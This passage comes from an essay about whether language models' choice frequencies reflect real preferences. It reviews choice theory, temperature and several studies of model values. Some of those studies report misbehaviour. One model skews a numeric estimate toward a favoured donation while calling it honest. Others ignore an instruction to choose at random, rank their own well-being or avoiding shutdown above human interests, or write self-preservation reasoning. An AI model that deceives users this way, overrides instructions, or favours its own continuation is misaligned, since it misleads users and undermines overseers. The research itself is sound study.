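The two theories make almost identical predictions for choices between two options. They agree exactly, for any number of options, if the variation in Thurstone's theory follows a lopsided curve called the double exponential distribution instead of a normal one. Yellott credits this result to Holman and Marley, and shows that no other distribution makes the theories agree exactly on choices among three options as well as two.

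So a programmer could replace the model's weighted draw by adding a random number from this distribution, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and always taking the highest total. The model would still name the limerick in 70% of runs, and nobody could detect the change by counting its answers.

Luce's rule doesn't describe people perfectly. Suppose a guest is equally likely to choose coffee or tea, and her host adds a second, identical cup of coffee to the tray. By Luce's rule, the probability that she chooses coffee rises from a half to two thirds, although she probably likes it no more than before. A sampler's probability of choosing coffee would rise by the same amount if the network gave the second cup the same logit as the first and left the other logits unchanged.

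### How much of the 70% is preference

In both theories, choice frequencies depend on the difference in utility divided by the noise. A woman who slightly prefers concerts to films, with a utility difference of 0.85 and a noise level of 1, chooses concerts 70% of the time. So does a woman who much prefers concerts but chooses more erratically, with a utility difference of 8.5 and a noise level of 10. Yellott proves that in Thurstone's theory with normal noise, changing the amount of noise doesn't change the predictions if the values change in proportion.

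Thurstone accepted this and used the spread of one sample's variation as his unit of measurement. The spread can also differ between samples, so two differences that are noticed equally often may not be equal in size. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three samples, each better than the one before. One of the two steps in quality is one and a half times as large as the other, but observers notice both 71% of the time because the larger step comes with more variation.

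A weaker assumption is that people choose the better option more than half the time. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) attributes this assumption to the psychologist Gustav Fechner and says that Mosteller and Nogee based their experiment on it. Under this assumption, we could infer from the 70% which task the model prefers, if it has preferences, but not how strong the preference is.

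Language models have the same problem, even though the engineer knows the sampling temperature and can work out the gap between the logits. The size of that gap depends partly on the temperature the developer used in training, so we can't infer from it how much the model cares about limericks, if it cares at all.

The same problem would arise in interpreting a drug's effect on choice. Suppose a woman chooses a concert over a film on 70% of evenings without the drug and 60% with it. A researcher who fits Luce's rule to her choices could conclude equally well that the drug roughly doubled the noise and left her utilities unchanged, or that it roughly halved the difference between her utilities and left the noise unchanged.

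More options would help if the drug affected them unevenly. If it halved the gap between concerts and films but not the gap between plays and films, her utilities must have changed. But if it halved every gap, the researcher would need a further assumption, such as that the utility of a cash prize equals its amount. Then a drug that dulled her interest in every prize equally would look like one that made her careless. Only the drug that made her careless would resemble a change in temperature, because it would leave her desires unchanged.

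The objection still fails on either interpretation, because an outside cause has changed how often the woman chooses concerts, yet she still prefers them to films. If she can keep a desire through such a change, a model's temperature setting doesn't by itself show that the model has no desires.

### Where the noise arises and who controls it

The sampler acts after the network computes its logits, whereas the noise in a brain may arise earlier, while the brain is evaluating the options. Spicer and colleagues mention both possibilities for people, who may value an outcome differently from one occasion to the next, or may have stable preferences and choose probabilistically.

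The difference affects how we should interpret the less common choice. If a woman's valuations fluctuate, she may want to see a film more on the evenings when she picks one. If the noise comes after the valuation, picking the film is more like taking the wrong tin in a supermarket. The 300 contract answers in the one-word case are like taking the wrong tin, because the network's logits were the same in every run. A shopper who takes the wrong tin still wants the right one, so late noise is not evidence against a steady desire for the limerick.

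We usually can't tell from choices alone where the noise arises, because adding random numbers to the logits would produce the same frequencies as the weighted draw. An experimenter who has a language model's program can check where the noise arises, but this is much harder to do with a person.

Control over the noise may be a more important difference. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016) describe a decision maker who balances the effort of avoiding mistakes against the benefit of choosing correctly. A simple example shows why some randomness can be worthwhile. Suppose the better of two options is worth 0.85 and the other nothing. Choosing at random takes no effort and yields 0.43 on average. Suppose also that the effort of choosing carefully equals the resulting reduction in entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. Always choosing the better option then takes 0.69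 in effort, leaving only 0.16. Choosing it 70% of the time yields about 0.60 and takes 0.08 in effort, leaving 0.51, the best possible result.

The best probabilities in this example follow the softmax formula, with the effort of taking care as the temperature. A deadline that made care harder would make the person's choices more random without changing what she wanted, which is similar to an engineer raising a model's temperature. If the stakes became ten times larger and care took the same effort, she would choose the better option more than 99.9% of the time, because she adjusts how consistent she is to how much the choice matters to her.

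Steverson and colleagues prove that their decision maker behaves just like one whose utilities are noisy and depend on the other options available. They consider this second description consistent with how the brain is thought to represent value. Because their result is mathematical, not experimental, it doesn't show which description is true of anyone's brain.

Animals may also benefit from controlling their own randomness. A bird that always returned to the best feeder it knew would never discover that a neighbour had started putting out better seed. It could get more food by exploring more when its usual feeder was often empty and less when food was reliable. A language model's sampling temperature, by contrast, usually stays the same whatever the model is writing about, because a company or user chose it in advance.

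However, the effect of temperature depends partly on the network's scores. When a user asks for the sum of two and two, a well-trained network scores "four" so far above the alternatives that sampling at a temperature of 1 almost never changes the answer. In principle, a network could also widen the gap between its scores for two tasks when the prompt describes the choice as important. It would then choose more consistently when the stakes were higher, somewhat as a careful person does. But training could produce this behavior whether or not anything mattered to the network.

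People can also look back at two inconsistent choices and reject one as a mistake. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They then showed the students where the choices conflicted with standard principles of rational choice and let them reconsider. On average, the revised choices fitted almost all of the principles better. Some students may have changed their answers because the question hinted that something was wrong. A model might respond to the same hint, and its second answer would be another sample.

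### What fits Luce's rule

A roulette wheel with seven red pockets and three black ones lands on red 70% of the time, so Luce's rule fits it perfectly, with a "utility" for red that is 0.85 higher than black's. Thurstone's theory also assumes very little about what produces the judgments. He let readers call the fluctuating process psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, since its nature made no difference to his law.

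The experiments on people therefore show that random choice doesn't rule out desire, but they give no positive reason to think that models have desires. Mosteller and Nogee's players wanted money even though they sometimes accepted and sometimes refused the same bet. But we also knew they wanted money because they worked for it, missed it when it was gone and spent it on things they liked. Nobody has comparable evidence about the wheel, and a language model's 70% would look the same whether it came from a preference or from something more like the wheel's pockets.

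## Model choices under different temperatures and contexts

To test whether a model's 70% probability of choosing an option is more like a preference or more like the odds on a roulette wheel, we can change one thing and ask again. A woman who prefers concerts to films should still prefer them if a friend mentions films first, or asks by text message instead of over dinner. If her answer changed every time, we would doubt that she had a preference. Researchers have tried many such changes on language models. In one large experiment, temperature had little effect on how a model ranked countries, but the kind of text it was writing had a large effect.

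### From paired choices to a ranking

Most of these experiments use forced pairs, in which a model sees two options and has to name one. Models use rating scales inconsistently, so a choice between two things gives cleaner data than a score out of ten. Models may also favour whichever option comes first, so experimenters ask each question in both orders. A model that always named the first option would then pick each option once. Experimenters repeat the questions many times, fit a score to each option, usually with a version of Thurstone's theory, and rank the options by score.

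In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used this method to ask 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from about 500 outcomes, such as receiving money, saving a life or avoiding being shut down. The choices were coherent, meaning that a single scale of values fitted them well. Larger models were more coherent, and models from different companies tended towards similar values. The results held when the questions were translated into seven languages, rephrased, given different option labels or preceded by unrelated text. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) summarises this study before testing its conclusion.

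Mazeika's team concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow, with stable rates of exchange between outcomes. For example, a model might trade a fixed number of lives in one country for one life in another. Some of the values were unsettling, since models seemed to prefer their own well-being to that of humans.

However, the fitting procedure treats any leftover inconsistency as random variation. In the opening case, it would give the limerick a slightly higher value than the contract and treat the 300 contract answers as noise. This is one of the four readings of the 70%, and the procedure assumes it without testing it. A system can also have coherent preferences without wanting anything. A program that always picked the option that came first alphabetically would have a perfectly coherent ranking, even if the options were presented in reverse order.

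### The temperature sweep

Kerche and colleagues had earlier given GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, 20.3 million comparisons of places and concluded that it consistently favoured wealthy Western ones. Trhlik and colleagues also tested countries first, using six questions and 15 countries, which make 105 pairs. Four questions were matters of taste: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two, about democracy and life expectancy, had more objective answers. The model answered each question about each pair 20 times with the countries in each order.

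In one of their main tests, the experimenters excluded pairs of answers that disagreed when they reversed the order of the options, which left about 80% of the data. This removes position effects, but it can also make a leaning look stronger than it is. Suppose a model choosing between a limerick and a contract picks the limerick 70% of the time in either order. Both answers will be "limerick" in 49% of pairs and "contract" in 9%, and the other 42% will disagree. With the disagreements excluded, the model picks the limerick in 49 of every 58 pairs, or 84%.

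The team ran Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at five temperatures below 1 and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each ranking with the one at temperature 1. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Temperature | Average correlation with the ranking at temperature 1 | Average movement per country, in places out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
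| 0 | 0.976 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.992 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.993 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.993 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.993 | 0.21 |

The rankings barely changed. The team also tested whether the model's individual decisions changed. Of 150 comparisons with temperature 1, 8 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce 7 or 8.

Changing the temperature mostly did not reverse the model's most common choice, even though the model wrote up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing and such reversals can happen with longer answers. This supports the idea that the leaning comes from the network and that the sampler only adds random variation.

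But a ranking is a poor way to detect the effect of temperature, because the odds can change a lot while the order stays the same, as in the earlier example with three words. The test of individual decisions is similarly weak, because it combines the 105 pairs and mainly detects shifts in a common direction. Lowering the temperature should raise the favourite's odds in every pair, but the favourite may be either country, so these changes largely cancel. The sweep therefore shows that the order of the countries stayed the same, but gives much less evidence about the odds.

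The rankings changed most at temperature 0, where one had a correlation of only 0.922 with its counterpart at temperature 1. Greedy decoding may have led the reasoning away from the model's most common conclusion, or the ranking may just have been coarser, because the team ran each question once in each order at temperature 0 instead of 20 times. The sweep covered only one model and no temperature above 1, where the reasoning would have been most erratic.

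### Whether a model can tell its own temperature

If a model could detect that its temperature was high, it might treat an odd answer as a chance result of sampling. Similarly, someone who has had three glasses of wine may notice that they are talking carelessly and take back a remark.

In late 2024, Comșa and Shanahan (2025, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*) told Gemini Pro 1.0, a Google model since replaced by newer ones, that it had a sampling temperature and asked whether that temperature was high or low. At 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 2, the model replied that its responses had been consistent and focused, and correctly estimated that the temperature was fairly low. At 1.5, it gave a garbled reply denying that it had such a setting.

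These are illustrations and not a measured success rate. A model with a habit of answering "low" would also have been right at 0.5.

The temperature is not an input to the network, so the network has to infer it from the text it has already produced. Anyone else reading that text could draw the same conclusion. Comșa and Shanahan still count a correct report of the temperature as minimal introspection, because they require only that a report be accurate and that the internal state it describes help to cause it. The temperature meets the causal requirement because it affects the text on which the report is based.

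A one-word answer gives the model very little evidence about its temperature. In the opening case, "contract" appears in about 15% of runs at a temperature of 0.5 and 40% at a temperature of 2. If a model is given these figures and initially treats the two settings as equally likely, its answer of "contract" should make it only about 73% confident that the temperature was 2, which is not enough for it to responsibly disown the answer.

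### The same choice in a news article and a Reddit post

For their main question, Trhlik's team kept the temperature fixed and varied the deployment context, the task within which a model makes its choice. A prompt might tell the model that it was writing a Reddit post, give it two options, and then ask it to write the post and state its choice. The other contexts were a news article, a school essay, a script for a video blog and a neutral version with only the question. The team tested five models: two Llama models, Qwen3-30B-MoE from China, Mistral Small 4 from France and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together, the models made more than 1.2 million choices.

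For the countries, the team compared every pair of contexts for each model and question. Of these 300 comparisons, 37% showed a significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the smaller Llama was the least, with 15. All five models leaned more towards poorer countries when writing a video script and more towards richer ones when given the bare question. On matters of taste, changing the context moved a country by about one place on average in the larger Llama's ranking, and by up to six.

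Sampling noise can't easily explain these shifts. When the team repeated the comparisons between contexts at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8, the larger Llama showed significant differences in 25 to 31 of 60, compared with 22 at a temperature of 1. Rewording the prompts without changing the context significantly changed a country's rank in 8.9% of tests, while changing the context did so in 35.6%. The team tried only one set of new wordings, though, so another set might have had a larger effect.

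The second experiment used 50 of the outcomes from Mazeika's study. The broad order was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, and nuclear war and mass extinction stayed near the bottom in every context. The finer order was less stable. On average, about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for example, it ranked stopping an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

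#### Exchange rates

To calculate an exchange rate, the experimenters set the score for "no change" to zero and divide one outcome's score by another's. Suppose a model scores a saved life at 10 and a million dollars at 5 when writing a news article, and at 10 and 2 when writing a Reddit post. A life is then worth two of the payments in the article and five in the post, a shift by a factor of 2.5. In the experiment, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest for the median pair of outcomes, averaged over the models. The models ranged from 1.69 for the smaller Llama to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate between money and a human life shifted by a median factor of 1.89.

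Exchange rates are better than raw percentages for comparing a model's choices across contexts. They are ratios of gaps, and temperature doesn't change these ratios for one-word answers. So if a model's exchange rates differ between two contexts, a difference in how randomly it chooses can't explain this on its own.

However, noise may account for some or all of the factor of 2.47. The highest of five noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even if nothing has changed. The tests of temperature and rewording covered only the countries, so we don't know how large a factor noise alone would produce.

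The choice of zero also matters. Suppose a model scores a life at 10, a million dollars at 5 and "no change" at 0. If a new context lowers "no change" to -5 and the experimenters reset it to zero by adding 5 to every score, the life scores 15 and the money 10. The rate falls from 2 to 1.5, even though the new context didn't affect how the model scored the life or the money. Something like this may have happened with Mistral Small 4, which ranked the status quo much lower when writing a Reddit post.

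Finally, much of the shift depended on letting the model reason first. Qwen3-30B-MoE's median factor was 2.33 when it could write out its reasoning but 1.36 when it had to answer at once, and its rankings also changed less without reasoning. Trhlik and colleagues compare the 1.36 with 2.47, the average for all five models, which makes the drop look a little larger than it was. For the countries, by contrast, the larger Llama was more sensitive to context when it answered at once, with significant differences in 41 of 60 comparisons, compared with 22 when it reasoned first. Context therefore has an effect even without reasoning, though reasoning can change the size of that effect a good deal.

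#### Whose preference changed

A model writing a video script may be choosing what the person on camera would choose, just as a speechwriter might praise tractors for a farmers' union and trains for a railway company without changing his mind about either. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.

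Their results count against Mazeika's claim of fixed exchange rates on either interpretation, since a rate measured in one context doesn't reliably predict the rate in another. But the results don't show that the models have no preferences. A man who always wants to fit in may wear a suit to a wedding and shorts to the beach, and his choices look inconsistent only if we ignore the occasion. One could also treat the model as a separate agent in each context, as Goldstein and Levinstein do with conversations.

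A steady desire to suit the occasion could explain almost any set of answers, as could the desire to please the user suggested earlier. Someone defending this explanation would have to use it to predict a model's choices in an untested context, such as a legal brief, much as Mosteller and Nogee used their utility curves to predict new choices.

### Short answers, long answers and repeated samples

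Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, examined whether language models, like people, sometimes choose one thing and argue for another. They tested five families of small open models, each with about seven to nine billion parameters, on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to tell people about her health. Telling them might express honesty and courage, while keeping quiet might express privacy and independence.

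For the short answers, a model picked an action, and the researchers credited the values behind it. For the long answers, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those whose values it most preferred, and values that tended to come early got high scores. Each method ranked up to 301 values, and the two rankings correlated only weakly. Asking for 5 arguments instead of 10 or 20 also changed the long-answer ranking.

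The weak correlation may come partly from the methods. Choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks. A woman who decides to tell a friend a hard truth might still begin by explaining why she almost didn't. The study also used another model, GPT-4o, to identify which values each long argument expressed.

Nair and Wang's test of repeated samples avoids this problem by comparing long responses with each other. They drew ten long responses to each question at a temperature of 0.9 and compared the value rankings from different draws. The rankings agreed more closely in models trained further after pretraining, and more closely for everyday dilemmas than for questions about crime, technology or politics. This fits the earlier point that a pretrained model predicts many different writers, while later training narrows the range of answers it gives. The narrower range could reflect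 steadier values, or just a learned, standard way to open an essay.

Developers have reported instability of this kind in their own models. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Trhlik and colleagues, it showed that the model's choices between pairs of options shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. The test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about welfare, but it suggests that the effect of rewording depends on what the new words convey. Mazeika's team changed capitalization and labels, which give a model no new information, whereas a different person asking might want a different answer.

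### Steady models that disagree

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models to write out probabilities themselves. In the main experiment, each prompt described a traveller and a departure airport and listed 300 possible destinations in the United States, and the model wrote a probability for each one. The researchers repeated each prompt up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2.

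The set of most probable destinations stabilized quickly. For flights from Indianapolis, Llama-3.3-70B gave nonzero probability to 19 destinations in a single answer and to only 32 across all 20 answers. The set was much less stable for a smaller, eight-billion-parameter Llama, growing from 29 destinations to 100. The researchers report that their main findings also held at other temperatures and under greedy decoding.

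The most likely destinations differed from model to model. Llama models of different sizes had the same top five in fewer than 13% of cases. Changing the model altered the probabilities more than changing the traveller, the season or other details in the prompt.

These written figures are different from sampling probabilities. A model could write "Denver, 30%" in every run, and the sampling probability of those words would then be close to 100%. The figures also describe what a traveller would choose, so they are not direct evidence of what the model wants. They are still a reason not to assume that a stable answer is correct. If two forecasters each repeat the same forecast every time they are asked, but one predicts rain and the other sun, at least one of them is wrong every time.

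### Firm answers without grounds

A model can also give the same answer every time when the information it has doesn't determine the answer. Suppose Ana ranks ten dishes, with sushi first, tacos third, pasta fourth and soup tenth. Her ranking doesn't settle whether she would rather have sushi and soup or tacos and pasta, because she might care more about getting sushi or more about avoiding soup.

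Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, put questions like this to four models. The models nearly always chose the bundle that contained the single highest-ranked item, even when the other bundle had more than 20 items, and usually didn't mention that this choice rested on an assumption. When one bundle was better item by item, the models almost always chose it, so they could follow the rankings.

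Two of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, let users set the temperature. Hosseini and colleagues gave each one 60 comparisons that had no answer, at temperatures of 1 and 0. Neither model said at either temperature that it couldn't decide. An experimenter who looked only for stability would count these choices as very firm preferences.

The form of the question can matter a great deal in such cases. In another task, the researchers described someone's preferences as a long list of paired comparisons and asked which of two items the person preferred. When the list was longest and didn't determine the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never said so in a free-form response, but it chose a multiple-choice option for insufficient information every time one was offered. Adding that option also reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33% when the list did determine the answer.

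All these questions were about somebody else's preferences, so the answers don't reveal the models' own. They do show how a model could choose consistently without having a preference. A model with no interest in either task might follow a simple rule, such as naming the more creative one, and so choose the limerick in both orders and at every temperature. Forced pairs make this hard to detect because the model can't answer "neither" or "I can't compare them".

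Some of the steadiest answers in the country experiment were about democracy and life expectancy, which are not matters of taste. On both, the larger Llama ranked every one of the richer countries above every one of the poorer ones in all five contexts, presumably because it had learned some facts about the world. It would be a mistake to read these answers as a desire for the Swiss to outlive Nigerians, so a tendency needs more than consistency across contexts to count as a desire.

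The choices were also hypothetical. A model that chose a million dollars over the lives of 100 bees received no money, and no bees died. Its choice shows which words it tends to produce when someone describes the two outcomes, but not whether it would give up anything to bring either about.

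## Tests of persistence, cost and internal causes in models

A woman who spends three evenings struggling with an airline's broken website to book a flight to Lisbon, or pays double the usual fare, gives much better evidence that she wants to go than one who only says she would love to see the city. Researchers have started to run comparable tests on language models. They give a model a task that keeps failing and count its attempts, attach a penalty to the option it seems to prefer, or alter the network and see whether its choices change.

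Such tests can show some of the structure that philosophers expect a desire to have, which choice frequencies can't show. But a model could also pass them because it is playing a character, obeying an instruction, or imitating how people behave in the text it learned from. The experiments differ a good deal in which of these explanations they rule out.

### Trying again after failure

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave three models access to a Bitcoin wallet and asked them to send 0.01 bitcoin to a recipient. The tool for sending money always returned an error. Recipients included an animal charity (The Humane League), a coffee fund and the Chinese Communist Party, and one version let the model choose the recipient. The researchers ran each version 50 times and counted how many times the model tried to send the money before giving up.

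All three models tried harder for some recipients than for others, but they differed greatly in how persistent they were. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 tried three times to pay The Humane League, waiting longer between attempts, and then asked the user how to proceed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more persistent. When it could choose the recipient, 68% of its runs reached the researchers' limit of 300 turns, after about 149 attempts each.

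That limit stopped 106 of Gemini's 850 runs and none of the other models' runs. The researchers counted each stopped run at the number of attempts it had reached, so Gemini's averages are too low, especially for the recipients it made the most attempts to pay. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose 68% of runs continue after 149 failures and the chance of giving up is the same after each failure. That chance is then about 0.26%, and the average would be about 124 attempts with the limit and 390 without it.

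The researchers also asked each model, in separate conversations, to rate from 0 to 100 how much it would like a donation to each recipient. The correlation between these ratings and the average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini. The ratings therefore predict effort, but only loosely. Even for Claude, they account for less than 40% of the variation in attempts between recipients.

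Obedience explains why the models tried at all, since a user had asked for the transfer and the error messages in the Claude run included advice to retry. It doesn't easily explain why the results differed by recipient, because the requests were otherwise the same. Caution might explain the difference. GPT-5.5 refused outright to pay the Trump Campaign in 47 of 50 runs. Betley and colleagues left refusals out of the averages, but the model may have tried less hard in the other three runs for the same reason. Comparing two uncontroversial recipients would avoid this problem.

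Role-play and imitation are harder to rule out, because a model that predicts what a kind assistant would do should also make more effort for a charity than for a coffee fund, whether or not it cares about either.

William James contrasted Romeo, who finds another way to Juliet when a wall blocks him, with iron filings, which stay pressed against a card that separates them from a magnet. A model that repeats a failed payment 149 times is more like the filings by this test, but this experiment offered no other way to send the money.

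### Leanings that go against the instructions

Two other experiments in the same study gave the models more room to find other means. In one, the user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the user and the friend will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Other runs keep the threshold but swap the causes. Swapping them doesn't change the number of spots, so it shouldn't change an honest estimate.

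Most of the models gave estimates that favoured the good cause. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was 40 million or less. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then 52.6, 48 and 41 million, and finally answered 36 million. Along the way it repeatedly described its estimates as honest.

This resembles the test that Stalnaker's theory suggested for the opening case, where the experimenter says that someone has mixed up the forms. A model that only had a habit of guessing high would do so in both versions. These models changed their answers when the consequences changed, as we would expect if the answers served a goal. In its reasoning, Claude also took several routes to the same result, revising the number of spots per giraffe more than once.

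The models may have been pursuing what they took to be the user's goal. A small Qwen model, whose estimate also favoured the good cause, wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted the good donation, which is a reasonable guess about most people. Telling the models that this user hoped to lose the bet would help to separate a leaning towards good causes from a tendency to please the user, though it might also give the models a reason to resist the user.

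In the second experiment, the user says that some friends visiting Los Angeles can't agree on what to do for the weekend and asks the model to choose between two activities completely at random. The researchers used 100 activities, from mini-golf to deer hunting, and had each model rate them in separate conversations. The correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82 for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.61 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8. Random choices would have given a correlation near zero.

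Some runs gave the models a tool for choosing fairly. One tool was a clock that showed the exact time, so a model could choose by whether a digit was odd or even. The correlation still stayed above 0.5 for all of these models except Claude Opus 4.8, for which it became slightly negative. With the clock, a model was still free to decide which activity an odd digit stood for. Another tool flipped a coin, which left the model almost no freedom, although it could in principle have ignored the result. With the coin, the correlation was close to zero for every model.

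Simple obedience can't explain these results, because the models were going against a clear instruction, but concern for the friends might. A model could avoid hunting trips because it thinks they are bad for people. Betley and colleagues tested this by also asking how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. Claude Opus 4.7's own ratings still predicted its picks after controlling for the welfare ratings (a correlation of 0.44), while the welfare ratings had a correlation of only 0.08 with its picks after controlling for its own ratings. For Claude Opus 4.8 the pattern was reversed, with correlations of 0.14 for its own ratings and 0.35 for the welfare ratings.

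Imitation could still explain the results of both experiments. People skew their estimates in favour of good causes and are bad at choosing randomly, so a model trained on their writing may have learned both tendencies.

### Paying for a preferred topic

The earliest of these tests of cost used imaginary costs. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had models choose between earning more points and either avoiding a pain or gaining a pleasure of a stated intensity. On at least one version of the task, each of four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, gave up the extra points in most of its answers once the pain or pleasure passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every intensity.

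The design can't distinguish a model that weighs its own pain from one that has learned how people weigh theirs, because both could switch at a threshold. Nothing in the test hurt, and the points were worthless. Anyone who has read about people in pain could predict that they would give up points to avoid agony but put up with a pinprick.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, had models act on their choices over many steps. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three wordings of the question 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness. The researchers then built a virtual hallway with four rooms, each containing 20 letters for the model to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism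 of the model. Each model explored for ten sessions with no prices, ten in which rooms charged the model for entering and ten in which rooms paid the model to enter.

The prices began after the model had read four letters. It received 200 coins, and entering the favourite room then cost 20 coins, the coding and repetitive rooms 10 each and the criticism room 2. In the sessions with rewards, the favourite room paid 2 coins, the coding and repetitive rooms 10 each and the criticism room 20. The table gives the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite room, which would be 25% if it read equally in all four.

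| Model | No prices | Rooms charge for entry | Rooms pay for entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 comes closest to having a preference that it would pay for. It read more letters in its favourite room than in any other under all three conditions, although with rewards the difference from the criticism room was small (3.6 letters against 3.3). Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference when exploring was free, but it read criticism most once that paid best. Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference to begin with. When rooms paid, it spent much of its time going in and out of the criticism room without reading anything, and collected 1,150 coins per session on average.

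Tagliabue and Dung argue that a share of about 25% still indicates a strong preference when the favourite room costs ten times as much as the cheapest. This argument depends on the coins mattering to the models, but the models gave up very little by spending them. Coins could buy only entry to rooms, and nobody told the models why they should save them. Entry to a room with 20 letters cost 20 coins, however many letters the model read. In every session for which the researchers recorded a final balance, Opus 4 finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins.

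The shares also include the four letters that each model read before prices began. Sonnet 4 read about 14 letters per session in sessions where rooms began charging for entry, so nearly 30% of its total came from the free period. The share of letters read after that period would better measure what it would pay for.

The instructions explain little here, because the researchers told the models only that each was an AI agent reading letters. They also gave no hint of which room a user would want the model to choose, so it is less likely that the models were trying to please. Role-play fits the results well. A model playing a thoughtful AI would say that consciousness interests it, go to the room with letters about consciousness and write regretful diary entries about chasing coins, as Opus 4 did. Tagliabue and Dung accept that role-play could fit their findings.

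### Restarting the reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, an experimenter can investigate what led to a choice. Suppose that in one run of the opening case the model writes, "A limerick would be more fun", and then names the limerick. She can delete that sentence and everything after it, then let the model continue a hundred times. If the model still names the limerick in nearly every run, the sentence probably made little difference, but if it does so in only 40, the sentence mattered.

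*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) developed this method, called resampling. Because a model may write the same idea again a few lines later, the researchers keep resampling until it no longer reappears, and call the number of rounds this takes the idea's resilience. They then compare the decisions in runs where the idea never returns with those in the original runs.

They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. If deleting an idea changes the probability of the limerick from 70% to 40%, the divergence is

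0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.19

Removing sentences about self-preservation from models' reasoning in a fictional office drama had an effect of roughly 0.002 in KL divergence, about the same as a change in probability from 70% to 67%. These sentences were also the easiest kind to remove. When a model writes about wanting to survive, the statement may therefore have almost no influence on what it does.

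To study an ordinary decision, the researchers had Qwen3-8B read résumés for a mid-level computing job and decide whether to offer an interview. They picked eight prompts on which the model's answers varied; on average, it said yes 46% of the time. For each résumé and each version of the candidate's name, they generated 500 runs and restarted each run once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and calculated how much each group changed the chance of an interview. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among those that lowered it most.

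This shows that some stated reasons affect the decision, which rules out the explanation that the model makes up its reasons after choosing. It doesn't show that the reasons are the model's own, because role-play or instruction-following would produce the same causal pattern. The model had been asked to do a recruiter's job, and a recruiter would worry about an overqualified candidate.

Another experiment by the team shows how an influence can act without appearing in any one sentence. The researchers told a model that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and selected reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the professor. When they pasted longer and longer parts of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the model became gradually more likely to give the professor's answer. The hint had affected many small steps, such as whether the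 model stopped to reconsider. A desire, if a model had one, might work in the same way, so an experimenter who looked only for a sentence expressing it could miss it.

Resampling could also show whether the 70/30 split in the opening case arises during the reasoning or only when the answer is sampled, which a tally of answers can't show. An experimenter with access to the reasoning could restart each run several times just before the answer. If each run's restarts still split 70/30, chance entered at the end. If they nearly always repeated the run's original answer, the reasoning had already determined it, and the 300 contract runs would be better candidates for a passing inclination to proofread.

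### Altering a preference inside the network

Resampling changes only the text, but researchers can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing its logits. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked in the activations for something that might represent how much a model favours a task.

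The researchers gave two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and had them choose which one to complete. They fitted a score to each task from these choices, as in the ranking experiments, and then looked for a weighted sum of activations that predicted the scores. They call the weights a preference vector. On tasks they hadn't used to find the vector, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's scores and 0.94 with Qwen's.

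The vector might predict the model's choices only because it represents the subject of each task, such as whether a task is mathematical when the model likes mathematics. To test this, the researchers kept the tasks fixed and changed the prompt. When they told the model "You adore cheese", the vector's scores for tasks about cheese rose, and these changes closely matched the changes in the model's choices.

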